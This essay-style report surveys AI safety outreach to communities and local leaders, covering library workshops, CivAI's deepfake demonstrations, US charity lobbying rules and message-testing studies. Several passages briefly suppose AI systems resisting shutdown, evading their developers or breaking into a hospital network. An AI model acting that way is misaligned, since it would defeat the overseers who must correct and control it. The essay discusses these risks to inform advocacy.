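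AI Safety Zambia started much smaller. Its two founders held their first meetup in Lusaka on 28 June 2026, in partnership with the online education company DeepLearning.AI. One of them, Lloyd Situmbeko, explained how neural networks learn and why chatbots can be convincing and wrong, and the other covered safety and governance. In the audience, a graphic designer worried that beginners would rely on AI before they had learned the craft, an educator worried about students' critical thinking, and a writer wanted culture and representation to count as part of AI safety. Participants were interested in governance but also wanted workshops on prompting and checking AI's answers. Many were students, software developers or other professionals, so the meetup is weak evidence about people who would never go to an AI event.

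### The Climate Outreach model

Advocacy groups mostly choose messengers by instinct or from people they already know. Climate Outreach, a British climate charity, is more systematic. Its Britain Talks Climate project began with a survey of 10,385 people and divides the public into seven segments by core values, not by age or income. Its free toolkit describes which arguments matter to each segment and whom its members trust to make them. An AI group using this approach might ask a retired police officer to talk about scams to people who care most about order and security, and a union officer to talk about hiring software to people who care most about fairness.

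A climate communications professional has proposed an equivalent for AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the low-cost version, researchers would ask the seven existing groups about AI, find out whom each group trusts, and test messages on them. Much of the background would come from a 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The proposer expects opinion in the targeted groups to shift modestly, by between a few percentage points and the low teens. One reader suspected that the proposal relied too heavily on the comparison with climate, and thought that policy staff and professional groups might be better audiences than the public.

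The doubt about the comparison seems right. Climate Outreach can stay neutral between political parties while relying on facts that nearly all climate scientists accept, whereas AI researchers have no such agreement about the risk of extinction. A toolkit on AI scams could be neutral in the same way, but one on superintelligence would have to take a side or spend much of its space on the disagreement, and a local council would be more reluctant to use it. It is also unclear how much Climate Outreach has achieved. Bodies from local councils to the UN's climate panel have used its work, which is good evidence that communicators find it useful but not that it changed public opinion.

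### Listening in Greater Manchester

Researchers in Greater Manchester put more effort into hearing from residents and documented their work better than the advocacy groups have. Their People's Panel for AI began with a six-month pilot in 2022 that cost about £10,000 plus donated time. The researchers held roadshows in community centres, where they explained AI and debated real cases with people from two marginalised communities. Volunteers then took two days of training to join the panel.

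At a panel session, a business presents a product for 20 minutes and answers questions from five to seven residents. The residents then spend 25 minutes on their own, listing the product's intended and unintended consequences and deciding which to encourage and which to prevent. Their chair reports back, and the business responds.

*Building Trust* (Crockett, Latham and colleagues, 2023) reports that understanding of AI rose by 33% among 29 people at the roadshows, and that 57% of participating businesses said the panel had influenced their ethical practices and product design. There were only four sessions, so 57% probably means four responses out of seven, and three of the paper's six authors worked for companies that took part. Even so, getting a company to change a product after two hours with local residents is a more tangible result than most briefings produce.

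Manchester City Council held five more roadshows with the researchers in May and June 2024. Just over 40 residents came, about eight per session, and three researchers led each one. They discussed robot pets, automated decisions in social care, and whether they would let an elderly relative use a self-driving wheelchair. The Local Government Association's *Manchester City Council* reports average increases of over 30% in awareness of AI in everyday life, trust in AI systems, and confidence in challenging automated decisions. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this would last, and an hour with friendly researchers may have made people's answers more generous.

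Safety groups may not want this rise in trust. The Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *What's the secret to more meaningful conversations about AI?* reports a similar result at British science centres, where people became more positive about AI when they could connect it to things they cared about. A group that copies these formats to raise concern could reduce it instead.

A later project, PEAS in PODS, trained researchers to work with community groups as equals. It grew out of events where residents and researchers talked about AI over hot meals, according to the National Co-ordinating Centre for Public Engagement. Twenty-three researchers completed the training, and 11 went on to work with 21 people from three communities. The researchers brought some ideas for what they could make together, but the residents rejected most of them and suggested others.

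*PEAS in PODS* (Linn, 2025) gives practical advice that an advocacy group could use. The team first approached people whom each community already knew, then met residents in their own community spaces, because a university can be intimidating. Residents received £15 an hour in vouchers. Two community researchers with relevant personal experience advised the academics and reassured the residents. Elderly participants found travelling tiring even when the project paid for taxis. Linn helped lead the project, so this isn't an independent evaluation, but the advice doesn't depend on the survey scores.

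### An hour without slides

A small group could more easily copy the session that Tim Davies describes in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*. Davies had an hour with 31 people at a Women's Institute meeting in an English village hall, and deliberately brought no slides. Each table chose printed pictures that matched how they felt about AI. Davies then asked an AI system aloud for a short history of AI for the group, and a receipt printer printed its answer, which included comparisons to knitting and cake recipes. This led the group to discuss how the system worked and how much its answer depended on the request.

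After talking about subjects such as work and education, participants wrote messages to industry, government or their community, and 15 of the 31 handed one in. Davies acknowledges not having considered how several visually impaired participants would use the pictures, and time ran out before anyone could discuss the messages. Davies also followed each fear about AI with a hope, to avoid leaving people frightened, and one participant found the result too positive. Some thought the discussion encouraged them to engage with AI when they might have preferred to reject it. Safety advocates would probably make the opposite mistake and be too negative, so they should ask someone to tell them afterwards if they were.

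### Do advocates treat communities as channels?

Recruiting trusted messengers can look manipulative because an outside group decides what is true and what should happen, then finds someone popular to repeat it. The congregation didn't choose the message and may not know who paid for the curriculum. If an oil company supplied sermons on energy policy, many people who support AI safety would object. Pastors can partly address this by telling people who wrote the material and what the writers want, but the group would still have decided on the message in advance.

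Communities have evidence of their own. A warehouse steward sees what happens when software sets the pace of work, and a priest may be the only person a parishioner tells about a scam they are too embarrassed to report. Alston found that the communities most vulnerable to harm from AI were missing from discussions about how to respond. If so, specialists are missing what these communities know as well as failing to reach them.

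This answer is convincing for misuse and for AI at work. It is much weaker for loss of control, because no parish has lived through it and a priest can't tell from experience whether a future system would resist shutdown. People can still decide which risks they would accept for which benefits, and specialists have no special authority over that decision.

Advocates who give this answer also have to accept that communities may disagree with them. The evangelical leaders wanted AI to advance quickly, and the Manchester residents rejected most of the researchers' ideas. Before meeting a union branch, a safety group could consider whether it would still help if members cared more about a contract clause on workplace monitoring than a letter about superintelligence. Helping with the clause would give the branch a good reason to invite the group back.

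## What do outside training organisations do?

Most arguments about transformative AI come from specialists who have never met a county election official. Last-mile work means carrying those arguments to the local people who might act on them. Delivery companies use "last mile" for the final stretch to a customer's door, which is expensive because a van can stop at only one house at a time. Talks about AI have a similar problem, since a speaker in a library reaches only the people in the room, while a paper can reach specialists around the world.

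A local group can do this work itself or use a training organisation, an outside body that teaches audiences about AI or trains others to do so. The main reason to use one is to save time. If a good workshop takes 40 hours to prepare, a volunteer who gives it once spends all that time on one audience, while an organisation that gives it 50 times spends less than an hour of preparation on each. Its speakers also improve with practice, because they have already heard most of the questions. An outside organisation can also seem more neutral. A library that would turn away a group campaigning against superintelligence might welcome a charity that only offers to explain AI.

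Material written for every town may not suit any of them very well. For example, a workforce audience in Hawaii saw a slide about leading workshops "at your branch". An outside speaker may not know which local employer has just automated its call centre, or which councillor people listen to. The speaker also goes home afterwards, so anyone in the audience who wants to act the following week may have nobody to ask.

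### The AI Safety Awareness Project

The AI Safety Awareness Project started with volunteers. In early 2025 it was recruiting under the name AI Safety Awareness Foundation. It argued that better AI laws start with better informed constituents. It thought local people made the best workshop leaders, even if they knew nothing about AI, because their job was to guide a discussion and make sure everyone got a turn. It would supply slides, questions and training, and it hoped to work with unions, churches, schools and libraries.

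The AI Safety Awareness Project's standard workshop lasts 90 minutes. The project ran it in several US cities in April 2025, advertising a short talk, live demonstrations and forecasting exercises (AI Safety Awareness Project, 2025). Public libraries then became the project's main partners, probably because they have free rooms, regular visitors and a reputation for not taking sides. In August 2025 the Chicago Public Library offered one version of the workshop for a general audience and another for older adults.

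The AI Safety Awareness Project had run more than 50 library workshops for more than 1,000 people by January 2026, or about 20 people per workshop, according to *AI Safety & Libraries*, its slides for training library staff. Chi Hack Night's *Online* (2026), an announcement of a December talk to a civic technology group in Chicago, lists the project's partnerships with six state libraries and the city library systems of Chicago, Seattle and Oakland.

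Training librarians to lead sessions could reach many more people than sending speakers. The Illinois Heartland Library System offered library staff 300 free places at one of the project's webinars. If all the places filled and one librarian in ten then ran a single workshop for 20 people, 600 people would attend, more than half the number the project's own speakers had reached in 50 workshops.

The training prepares librarians for sceptical visitors. It recommends taking a position between those of people who call AI a corporate scam and people who want companies to develop it faster. It also covers common questions, such as whether AI is just autocomplete, whether we can simply turn it off, and whether present harms deserve more attention than future ones. The speaker gives the answers, which are not on the slides, so a librarian who downloads the slides without attending will have little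 more than the questions.

Mistakes spread through this kind of training too. One slide gives 13 December 2027 as the date when a company will announce the first AGI, but the forecast it cites is about "weakly general" AI, which is easier to achieve. Another slide has the claim, in capitals, that AI is not software. That takes the idea of "grown, not built" too far, because an AI system is still software, and IT staff will dispute the claim if a librarian repeats it to them. These errors would be small in one talk, but they matter more when hundreds of people may copy it.

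### Support for librarians, and the limits of a neutral name

The AI Safety Awareness Project has offered libraries continuing support, which addresses the complaint that trainers disappear. In autumn 2026 it worked with libraries and other educators in a coalition called AI Safety Conversations, which offered weekly office hours and a call between libraries every two weeks, according to *Intentional AI conversations at your library* (2026) from WebJunction, a training site for library staff. The project also put together a free kit with discussions at three levels of difficulty, a guide to leading them, a glossary and a feedback form. It reassures librarians that they don't need to know all the answers as long as they know their community.

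*Libraries at the Forefront of AI* (2026), by the AI Safety Awareness Project, gave the aim for October as "hundreds of library staff leading hundreds of conversations". It is unclear whether libraries came close. The December announcement mentions "dozens of individual branches", but it lists the big city systems separately, and each of those has many branches.

Libraries can also run this training without an outside organisation. LibraryLinkNJ reports that a New Jersey programme started with 20 library staff as "AI Ambassadors" and trained more than 750 people in a year, covering generative AI, ethics and uses in libraries. The ambassadors are colleagues of the people they train and will still be there next year. They may know less about loss of control, so it might make sense for an outside organisation to train them.

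It is harder to say how neutral the material is. Delaware Libraries (2026) told staff that a September training session by the project would prepare them to lead public discussions with titles including "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence". That title already gives an answer to the discussion's main question. But the same update offered staff a course on avoiding AI products and pointed them to hands-on workshops in using particular chatbots. A library can be neutral by offering all of these, even if no single session is neutral.

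An outside group can lose a library's backing, as the AI Safety Awareness Project did in Seattle. In 2025 Emily B. announced a series "in partnership with" the project on the Seattle Public Library's blog. The post shared the project's reading list, which included *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superhuman AI would kill us all. The library cancelled one of the four sessions. *Understanding AI* (2026), the project's listing for a workshop at the Magnolia branch, carries a notice that the library does not host, sponsor or endorse the event. That may be the standard wording for anyone who books a room, but it still means the workshop did not have the library's backing. The listing showed three people signed up, although others may have come without registering.

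### A week in Hawaii

The project tailored its work to Hawaii more than to any other place. From 27 April to 1 May 2026 it ran free events on Oʻahu, Maui, Kauaʻi and Hawaiʻi Island, along with a statewide symposium in Honolulu. The Hawaii State Public Library System's *Hawai‘i AI Safety Week* (2026) advertised sessions on privacy, policy and avoiding scams for everyone from students to professionals.

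More than ten local partners took part, and they supplied much of what an outside group lacks. Hawai'i AI Safety Week's *AI for Kupuna* (2026; kūpuna are elders) lists a session on scams at the ʻAiea library, co-hosted by AARP, which represents older Americans, and a group called Tech Savvy Teens. People who would never attend a talk on superintelligence might well go to that one with a friend from AARP. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaii Statewide AI Safety Week* (2026) names the Hawaii Center for AI as a supporter of the Honolulu workshops. The AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Week Kauaʻi Events* (2026) lists a county employee as the contact for disability aids, a small role that still gave the project a link to county government.

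The symposium was more demanding. Hawai'i AI Safety Week's *Hawai'i Statewide AI Safety Symposium (O'ahu)* (2026) lists 90-minute workshops on superintelligence and healthcare, a session on AI policy, and a two-hour session where participants would test language models, with a track for people without technical skills. The day ended with a panel on Hawaii's future with AI. A resident could therefore learn about scams on Monday and evaluate a chatbot by the end of the week, which is a better introduction to the subject than one talk.

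In June, the state's workforce council brought the project back to give a keynote by video. This is one of the few signs of continued contact, though the council may have planned both events from the start.

### CivAI's demonstrations

CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, tries to teach officials what AI can do by demonstrating it. Its software takes information about a person from the web, such as a LinkedIn profile, and uses publicly available AI tools to write a scam email that mentions their job, or to make a compromising fake picture or a scandalous news story about them.

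In May 2025 CivAI gave this demonstration to legislative staff in Sacramento. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, agreed to be the subject, and the software made copies of his voice and image that he called "strikingly accurate". The demonstration also showed fake news about polling stations closing on election day because of threats. Lowenthal told Pluribus News (*AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*) that it had been a wake-up call and that regulation was far behind.

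CivAI's founders, two software engineers, don't recommend particular policies. They hope legislators' decisions will reflect what the technology can do now. But choosing what to demonstrate also influences legislators. An audience that watches an hour of fraud without seeing AI find tumours will probably leave wanting more regulation. Lowenthal, a member of the Assembly's privacy committee, may have wanted it already.

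CivAI calls its demonstrations incontrovertible, and they are good proof that a cheap tool can copy a voice. They can't show how often criminals copy voices or which law would stop them. Demonstrations are also much better at illustrating misuse than loss of control, because an official can watch an AI write a scam email but not a future system evading its developer.

Arizona is the clearest case of outside training reaching local officials. CivAI gave its training tool to Michael Moore, who ran information security for the secretary of state. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," Moore told Pluribus News. He showed the tool to election officials in all 15 Arizona counties and to three or four other states' offices. CivAI's two engineers in California could hardly have arranged those meetings as easily. Moore also had authority over the subject and would still be there when a county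 had a question.

The training organisations also rely on one another. The AI Safety Awareness Project uses a CivAI demonstration in its own workshops.

### Torchbearer's citizens

Torchbearer Community teaches people to persuade politicians. It began in 2025, when Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour asked for volunteers. Leahy runs the AI start-up Conjecture, which Alfour co-founded, and Alfour also helped set up ControlAI. Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team* says they asked for volunteers because legislators had heard from technical experts and also needed to hear from ordinary citizens.

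Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* lists a structured training programme for new advocates among the things the group is still building. The group already has MicroCommit, a website that gives people small tasks. More than 1,500 users have considered 8,500 requests, about six each, and the site and ControlAI have together sent lawmakers 140,000 messages. The group also has a local branch in Wisconsin and is setting up a network in Massachusetts involving seven lawmakers' offices.

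Torchbearer openly campaigns for legislation, so a public library would have more trouble presenting it as neutral. But its volunteers live in the communities they try to influence. A constituent who has met a state senator can call again a month later more naturally than a visiting speaker can.

### AI Safety Collab's courses

AI Safety Collab, a project of the European AI safety network ENAIS, is for local groups that want to run a structured course. In its call for organisers, ENAIS (2025) offered an eight-week course followed by an optional four-week project, with a choice of technical or governance track. The central team provides the curriculum, templates for applications and publicity, training for discussion leaders, and regular calls with organisers.

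The local organiser mainly has to find people. After signing up, which takes about 15 minutes, the organiser copies the application form, advertises the course and, if possible, recruits discussion leaders. If a group can't supply enough leaders, the centre tries to find some from other groups. After the course, the organiser meets individually with the most engaged participants. This is a good division of labour because an outside organisation can use the same curriculum in most places, but it needs somebody local to invite students to council meetings.

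Few mayors or pastors will take an eight-week course on AI, but the course can help local advocacy by preparing the people who will brief local leaders. Someone who has completed a course on AI governance is much less likely to struggle with a councillor's follow-up questions.

### From "Knowledge" to "Voice"

The AI Safety Awareness Project summarises its approach as "Knowledge → Opinion → Voice". On 21 May 2026, it gave a version of its workshop through WebJunction, a training platform for library staff.

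The assistant first learns how AI works and watches the CivAI demonstration. The AI Safety Awareness Project quotes Bernie Sanders and the Republican senator Dave McCormick to show how big a change AI may be. Later it quotes warnings from Republicans Josh Hawley and Spencer Cox and Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Gavin Newsom. Quoting both parties is sensible in a library because its visitors include people who vote for each.

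"Opinion" comes about halfway through the talk. The speaker leads a discussion of AGI that ends with whether we should create it at all, and the assistant thinks we shouldn't. But this comes before the section on superintelligence and loss of control, so the assistant answers without having heard the project's strongest reason for worry. That section includes several alarmed experts and none who think the alarm is overdone. An opinion would mean more if people heard both views before the discussion.

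For "Voice", the assistant picks one of the suggestions on the last slides. The next morning, the assistant calls the representative's office and tells an aide that AI is moving too fast. The aide asks what the representative should do about it. The assistant has no answer because the workshop didn't name a bill, so the aide records only that another caller is worried about AI.

Advocacy would have to begin there. An advocate could have told the assistant that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding safety duties for AI developers, and suggested asking the representative to preserve stricter state laws. The assistant would then have had something specific to pass on, but the advocate could no longer have claimed to be only educating, since a well-informed person could prefer a single national law.

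### What American charities may ask for

US tax law restricts some of these choices for charities. The AI Safety Awareness Project is a 501(c)(3) charity, and so is CivAI, according to CivAI's *Contact Us*. The US tax authority's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* sets out an absolute ban on supporting or opposing candidates. A charity can hold a public forum or publish a voter guide if it favours no candidate. Torchbearer is building guides to candidates' views on AI, and a charity that wanted to hand them out would have to check carefully that they meet this condition.

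Charities may, however, do some lobbying. The tax authority, the IRS, defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, including local council resolutions and ballot measures. Educational meetings don't count, and neither do attempts to influence executive or administrative bodies. For example, a charity could urge New York's new AI office to write strict rules without that counting towards its lobbying limit, though other lobbying laws might still require it to register.

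The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) draw the line quite precisely for charities that choose a spending limit. Speaking to a legislator is direct lobbying if the speaker refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. Speaking to the public generally becomes grassroots lobbying only if the speaker also encourages people to act. At a public workshop, the rules would work roughly like this:

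| What the speaker tells the audience | How the law treats it |
|---|---|
| "Congress is debating rules for AI developers." | Education |
| "Call your representative about AI." | Not lobbying, because it names no legislation |
| "We oppose the FRONTIER Act." | Generally not lobbying, because it asks for no action |
| "Call your representative and ask for a vote against the FRONTIER Act." | Grassroots lobbying, which is legal within limits |
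| "Vote for the candidate who opposes it." | Forbidden |

A charity can also publish research that takes a position, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion.

How much lobbying a charity can do depends on which of two tests applies. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities. The IRS considers all the circumstances, including hours worked by volunteers, and sets no percentage limit. A charity can instead choose the expenditure test by filing Form 5768. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the dollar limits for that test.

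Take a charity that spends $500,000 a year, all of it on its charitable purpose. Its limit for lobbying is 20% of that, or $100,000. If it spends $130,000, it pays a 25% tax on the extra $30,000, or $7,500. Its limit for grassroots lobbying, such as asking workshop audiences to call about a bill, is a quarter of the total limit, or $25,000. The charity loses its tax exemption if its average annual spending over four years is more than 150% of either limit, which here is $150,000 for all lobbying and $37,500 for grassroots lobbying. Larger charities can spend a smaller share. One that spends $2 million has a limit of $250,000, or 12.5%, and no charity's limit is above $1 million.

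The expenditure test counts only money spent, so unpaid visits to legislators don't count, although the staff time and overheads that support them do. This gives a training charity with many volunteers a good reason to choose the test. Churches can't choose it, so a congregation that organises letters to a senator about a bill has to rely on the vaguer test.

The law therefore allows much more advocacy than these workshops include. A charity could teach in a library and also meet a state senator about a bill. The project probably goes no further than "call your representative" because libraries would stop inviting it if it did. A separate local group could hold a meeting elsewhere the week after a workshop, for people who want to act. That would protect the library's neutrality and give the assistant in Ohio a meeting to attend.

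### Counting what happens afterwards

Most of the published figures describe what the organisations did. They are less informative about what their audiences did next.

| Organisation | What it reports | What would be more useful |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Awareness Project | More than 50 library workshops and 1,000 people by January 2026 | How many trained librarians led a session, and how many led a second |
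| CivAI | More than 100 briefings since 2023 | Which officials changed a procedure or a vote |
| Torchbearer Community | Hundreds of lawmakers contacted, dozens of meetings in person | How many meetings led to a public action |
| AI Safety Collab | 63% completed earlier courses; satisfaction was 8.9 out of 10 | What graduates were doing six months later |

A completion rate of 63% seems respectable for an eight-week course that people take in their spare time. The satisfaction score is harder to interpret because people who drop out often don't fill in the survey. If only the 63% who finished answered, and the rest would have given 5 out of 10, the average for everyone who started would be about 7.5. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether people will act, since they can enjoy a talk without acting on it.

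Short workshops may not change much. CTG UAlbany's *IMLS Best Practices Report* found that libraries often organise AI programmes as one-off events, and recommended structured long-term programmes instead. This recommendation favours AI Safety Collab's format, and to some extent the Hawaii week, over a single 90-minute session.

In a proper follow-up, evaluators would contact participants three and six months later. They would ask what participants remember, including how uncertain the forecasts are, and whether they have called a legislator, led a discussion or joined a group. They would also ask for details such as the date of a call, because people tend to overstate their good deeds. Evaluators would need a comparison group too, since many people who sign up for an AI workshop might have called a legislator anyway.

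A waiting list could provide a comparison group. The organisers would invite a random half of the people who register to attend immediately, and the other half to attend six months later. Suppose that during those six months, 10% of those who attended contact a legislator about AI, compared with 5% of those still waiting. Researchers would need roughly 435 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting that difference, so the project's first 1,000 library visitors would have been just about enough.

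Researchers could measure officials' behaviour directly. With a state's permission, they could show CivAI's demonstration to a random half of county election offices, send every office a harmless fake scam email a few months later, and compare how many staff in each half click on it. Arizona's 15 counties would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so several states would have to take part.

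## Should the message begin with extinction or with everyday harms?

AI safety groups disagree about what to tell local leaders first. Some open with the risk that AI could kill everyone. Others start with harms that people already see or expect soon, such as scams, lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children, and raise extinction later or not at all. According to *Messages, frames and messengers*, people who try to explain AI risk are "largely guessing". That is a little harsh, since researchers have tested several messages since 2024. But nobody appears to have tested one on mayors.

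### Who wants which message

ControlAI puts extinction in the first sentence of its statement and gives every audience the same message. García Martínez argues that leading experts describe the risk this way, so an adviser should not soften it. An advocate who changes the message to please one party will also lose people's trust once they notice the inconsistency.

In November 2026 MIRI took the extinction message to the general public, with a video meant for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the video doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten anyone. Most people already agree that extinction would be bad, so an advertisement has to explain how AI might cause it. Another user replied that many people already know the idea and distrust AI companies. Either way, American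 advocates now have to define "superintelligence", because the Trump administration has started calling AI in general "Super Intelligence".

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case for starting with everyday harms. It argues that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It therefore recommends that advocates build public pressure around jobs and children, then use it to win rules that also reduce the larger risks.

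*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it affected opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings about loss of control may work better once people have seen AI systems do serious things that nobody intended. Their study predates the incidents of summer 2026.

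John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, worries most about extinction but told Transformer that advocates have to take "side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of Humans First calls jobs, surveillance and data centres symptoms of one disease, which is unaccountable companies concentrating power. Anton Leicht fears that a movement that campaigns on everything will eventually drop extinction.

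### Does one worry crowd out another?

Critics of extinction warnings have the opposite fear to Leicht's, that the warnings distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports results from 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

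One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

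Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would change by the same amount if about one reader in four raised their rating by a point. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. Even after reading about catastrophe, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

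One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the third and largest experiment found a small, insignificant rise instead. The drop was probably a fluke, but British readers may have reacted differently, since half the people in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was.

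These are good experiments, but reading headlines on a screen is very different from attending a briefing. The main results also come from people rating each harm separately, so they could worry more about every harm at once, which a council with one free hour on its agenda can't do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't show what institutions fund or what regulators pay attention to.

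*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the experiments to argue that claims of distraction are usually false. That seems right for people reading the news, but it doesn't answer Leicht's worry about what survives when legislators bargain over a bill. State laws provide a little evidence on this. California and New York were the only states to pass companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and were also the first two to pass frontier safety laws. Concern about teenagers evidently didn't stop legislators there from addressing catastrophic risks, although both states may simply be more inclined to regulate technology.

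### Persuading people and moving them to act

People who argue about which message is best often don't say what they mean by "best". A message can change people's opinions without getting them to act, and one that does both can still be false.

A trial on another subject shows how large the gap between attitudes and action can be. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, gave about 3,500 British adults either one of five short texts defending protest or an unrelated text. All five improved attitudes to protest rights, and three made people say they were more willing to act. Only one, which described successful protests, led more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting MPs, and the increase was two percentage points. The text that improved attitudes most, about companies using the courts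 against protesters, didn't measurably change what people did.

People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with the climate group Extinction Rebellion that reached over 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. It compared urgent instructions with polite invitations to local events. People had said gentle messages would move them, but the experiment found the opposite.

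Most tests of AI messages measure opinions or intentions, so their results deserve some caution. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts on catastrophic risk, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. A story about gradual loss of control did best, but the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant. The study had no control group, and 20 participants were friends and family. Recruiting the other 80 cost $125.71, which is cheap for a pilot, but the results don't settle much.

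*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a more committed audience. Eighty-nine people answered surveys before and after a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. People who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical, so a county commissioner is unlikely to give a similar estimate after a briefing.

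### Extinction came last in two tests

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to get them to act, for example by signing a petition. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best, those about children did nearly as well and more consistently, and those about extinction did worst. People aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth.

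This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether the top one would get anyone to act, because people have to pick a favourite even if they would ignore all four. Focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the top result, because people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which presents the paper as the three organisations' joint work. They want the public to mobilise on AI, and the paper recommends the approach that Seismic's earlier survey had suggested. But they also write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to lose.

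In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a larger trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the total covers all participants, so we can't tell from it which text persuaded them.

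It isn't clear who paid for the trial. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group's request to donors for $52,750 to do this kind of research, names nine funders from the previous year, including the Climate Emergency Fund, but doesn't link any of them to the AI work. The group's climate funding could raise doubts about its finding that environmental harms were the strongest message, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

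Brodeur also found, in an online experiment on AI's energy use, that negative messages raised support for regulation. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. This is weak evidence about pastors and union officers, because the scientist and the journalist were strangers to the audience.

Extinction therefore did worst in both countries, but the best alternative differed. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test environmental harms, and jobs did only moderately well in Britain. A group that switches from extinction to everyday harms still has to choose which harms to emphasize.

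People do seem to care about extinction, despite the low scores. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China, participants considered preventing extinction from any cause a priority that deserved far more resources. But they may not see what they could do about it. Sherman told Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". The protest trial fits that view. For AI, the equivalent might be telling a mayor how Illinois came to require outside audits.

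ControlAI got more than a hundred British politicians to sign a statement that begins with extinction, but its advisers had 45 minutes, a list of famous signatories and an easy request, whereas these tests measured how the public responds to a short text. ControlAI also didn't brief a random half of the politicians on jobs instead, so its record shows that opening with extinction can work, but not that it works best. A private meeting with a mayor is much like one with an MP, while a congregation hearing one line in a sermon is closer to the people in the message tests.

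### Opening with resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position that fits neither message. They published it on 10 November to announce a new research nonprofit, STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, without assuming it will lead to a superintelligence that remakes society. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will.

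Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials will still take years. Many people don't think beyond this delay, either because they expect superintelligence to cure everything anyway or because the delay leads them to expect little from AI. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe. They criticise AI company heads, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, for thinking almost entirely about what AI can do. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions as if preserving them were the goal.

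The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends a range of defences against AI risk, centred on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover. This is a practical message for local leaders, who run many of the institutions that would need to be resilient. The paper describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regardless of its leaders' views on superintelligence, a county that runs a hospital could require a trial on its own patients before staff rely on such a tool.

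The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* describes the drawbacks of measures such as restricting what companies may release, and argues for forms of resilience that don't need them. An advocate who wants a ban can't honestly present this position as support for one.

The main question is whether slow institutions also slow down AI that acts against people's wishes. A hospital can take three years to adopt a new system, but an AI agent doesn't need the hospital's approval to break into its network. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. If reviewers accept papers by later agents, the case for relying mainly on resilience gets weaker.

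### Are extinction warnings supported?

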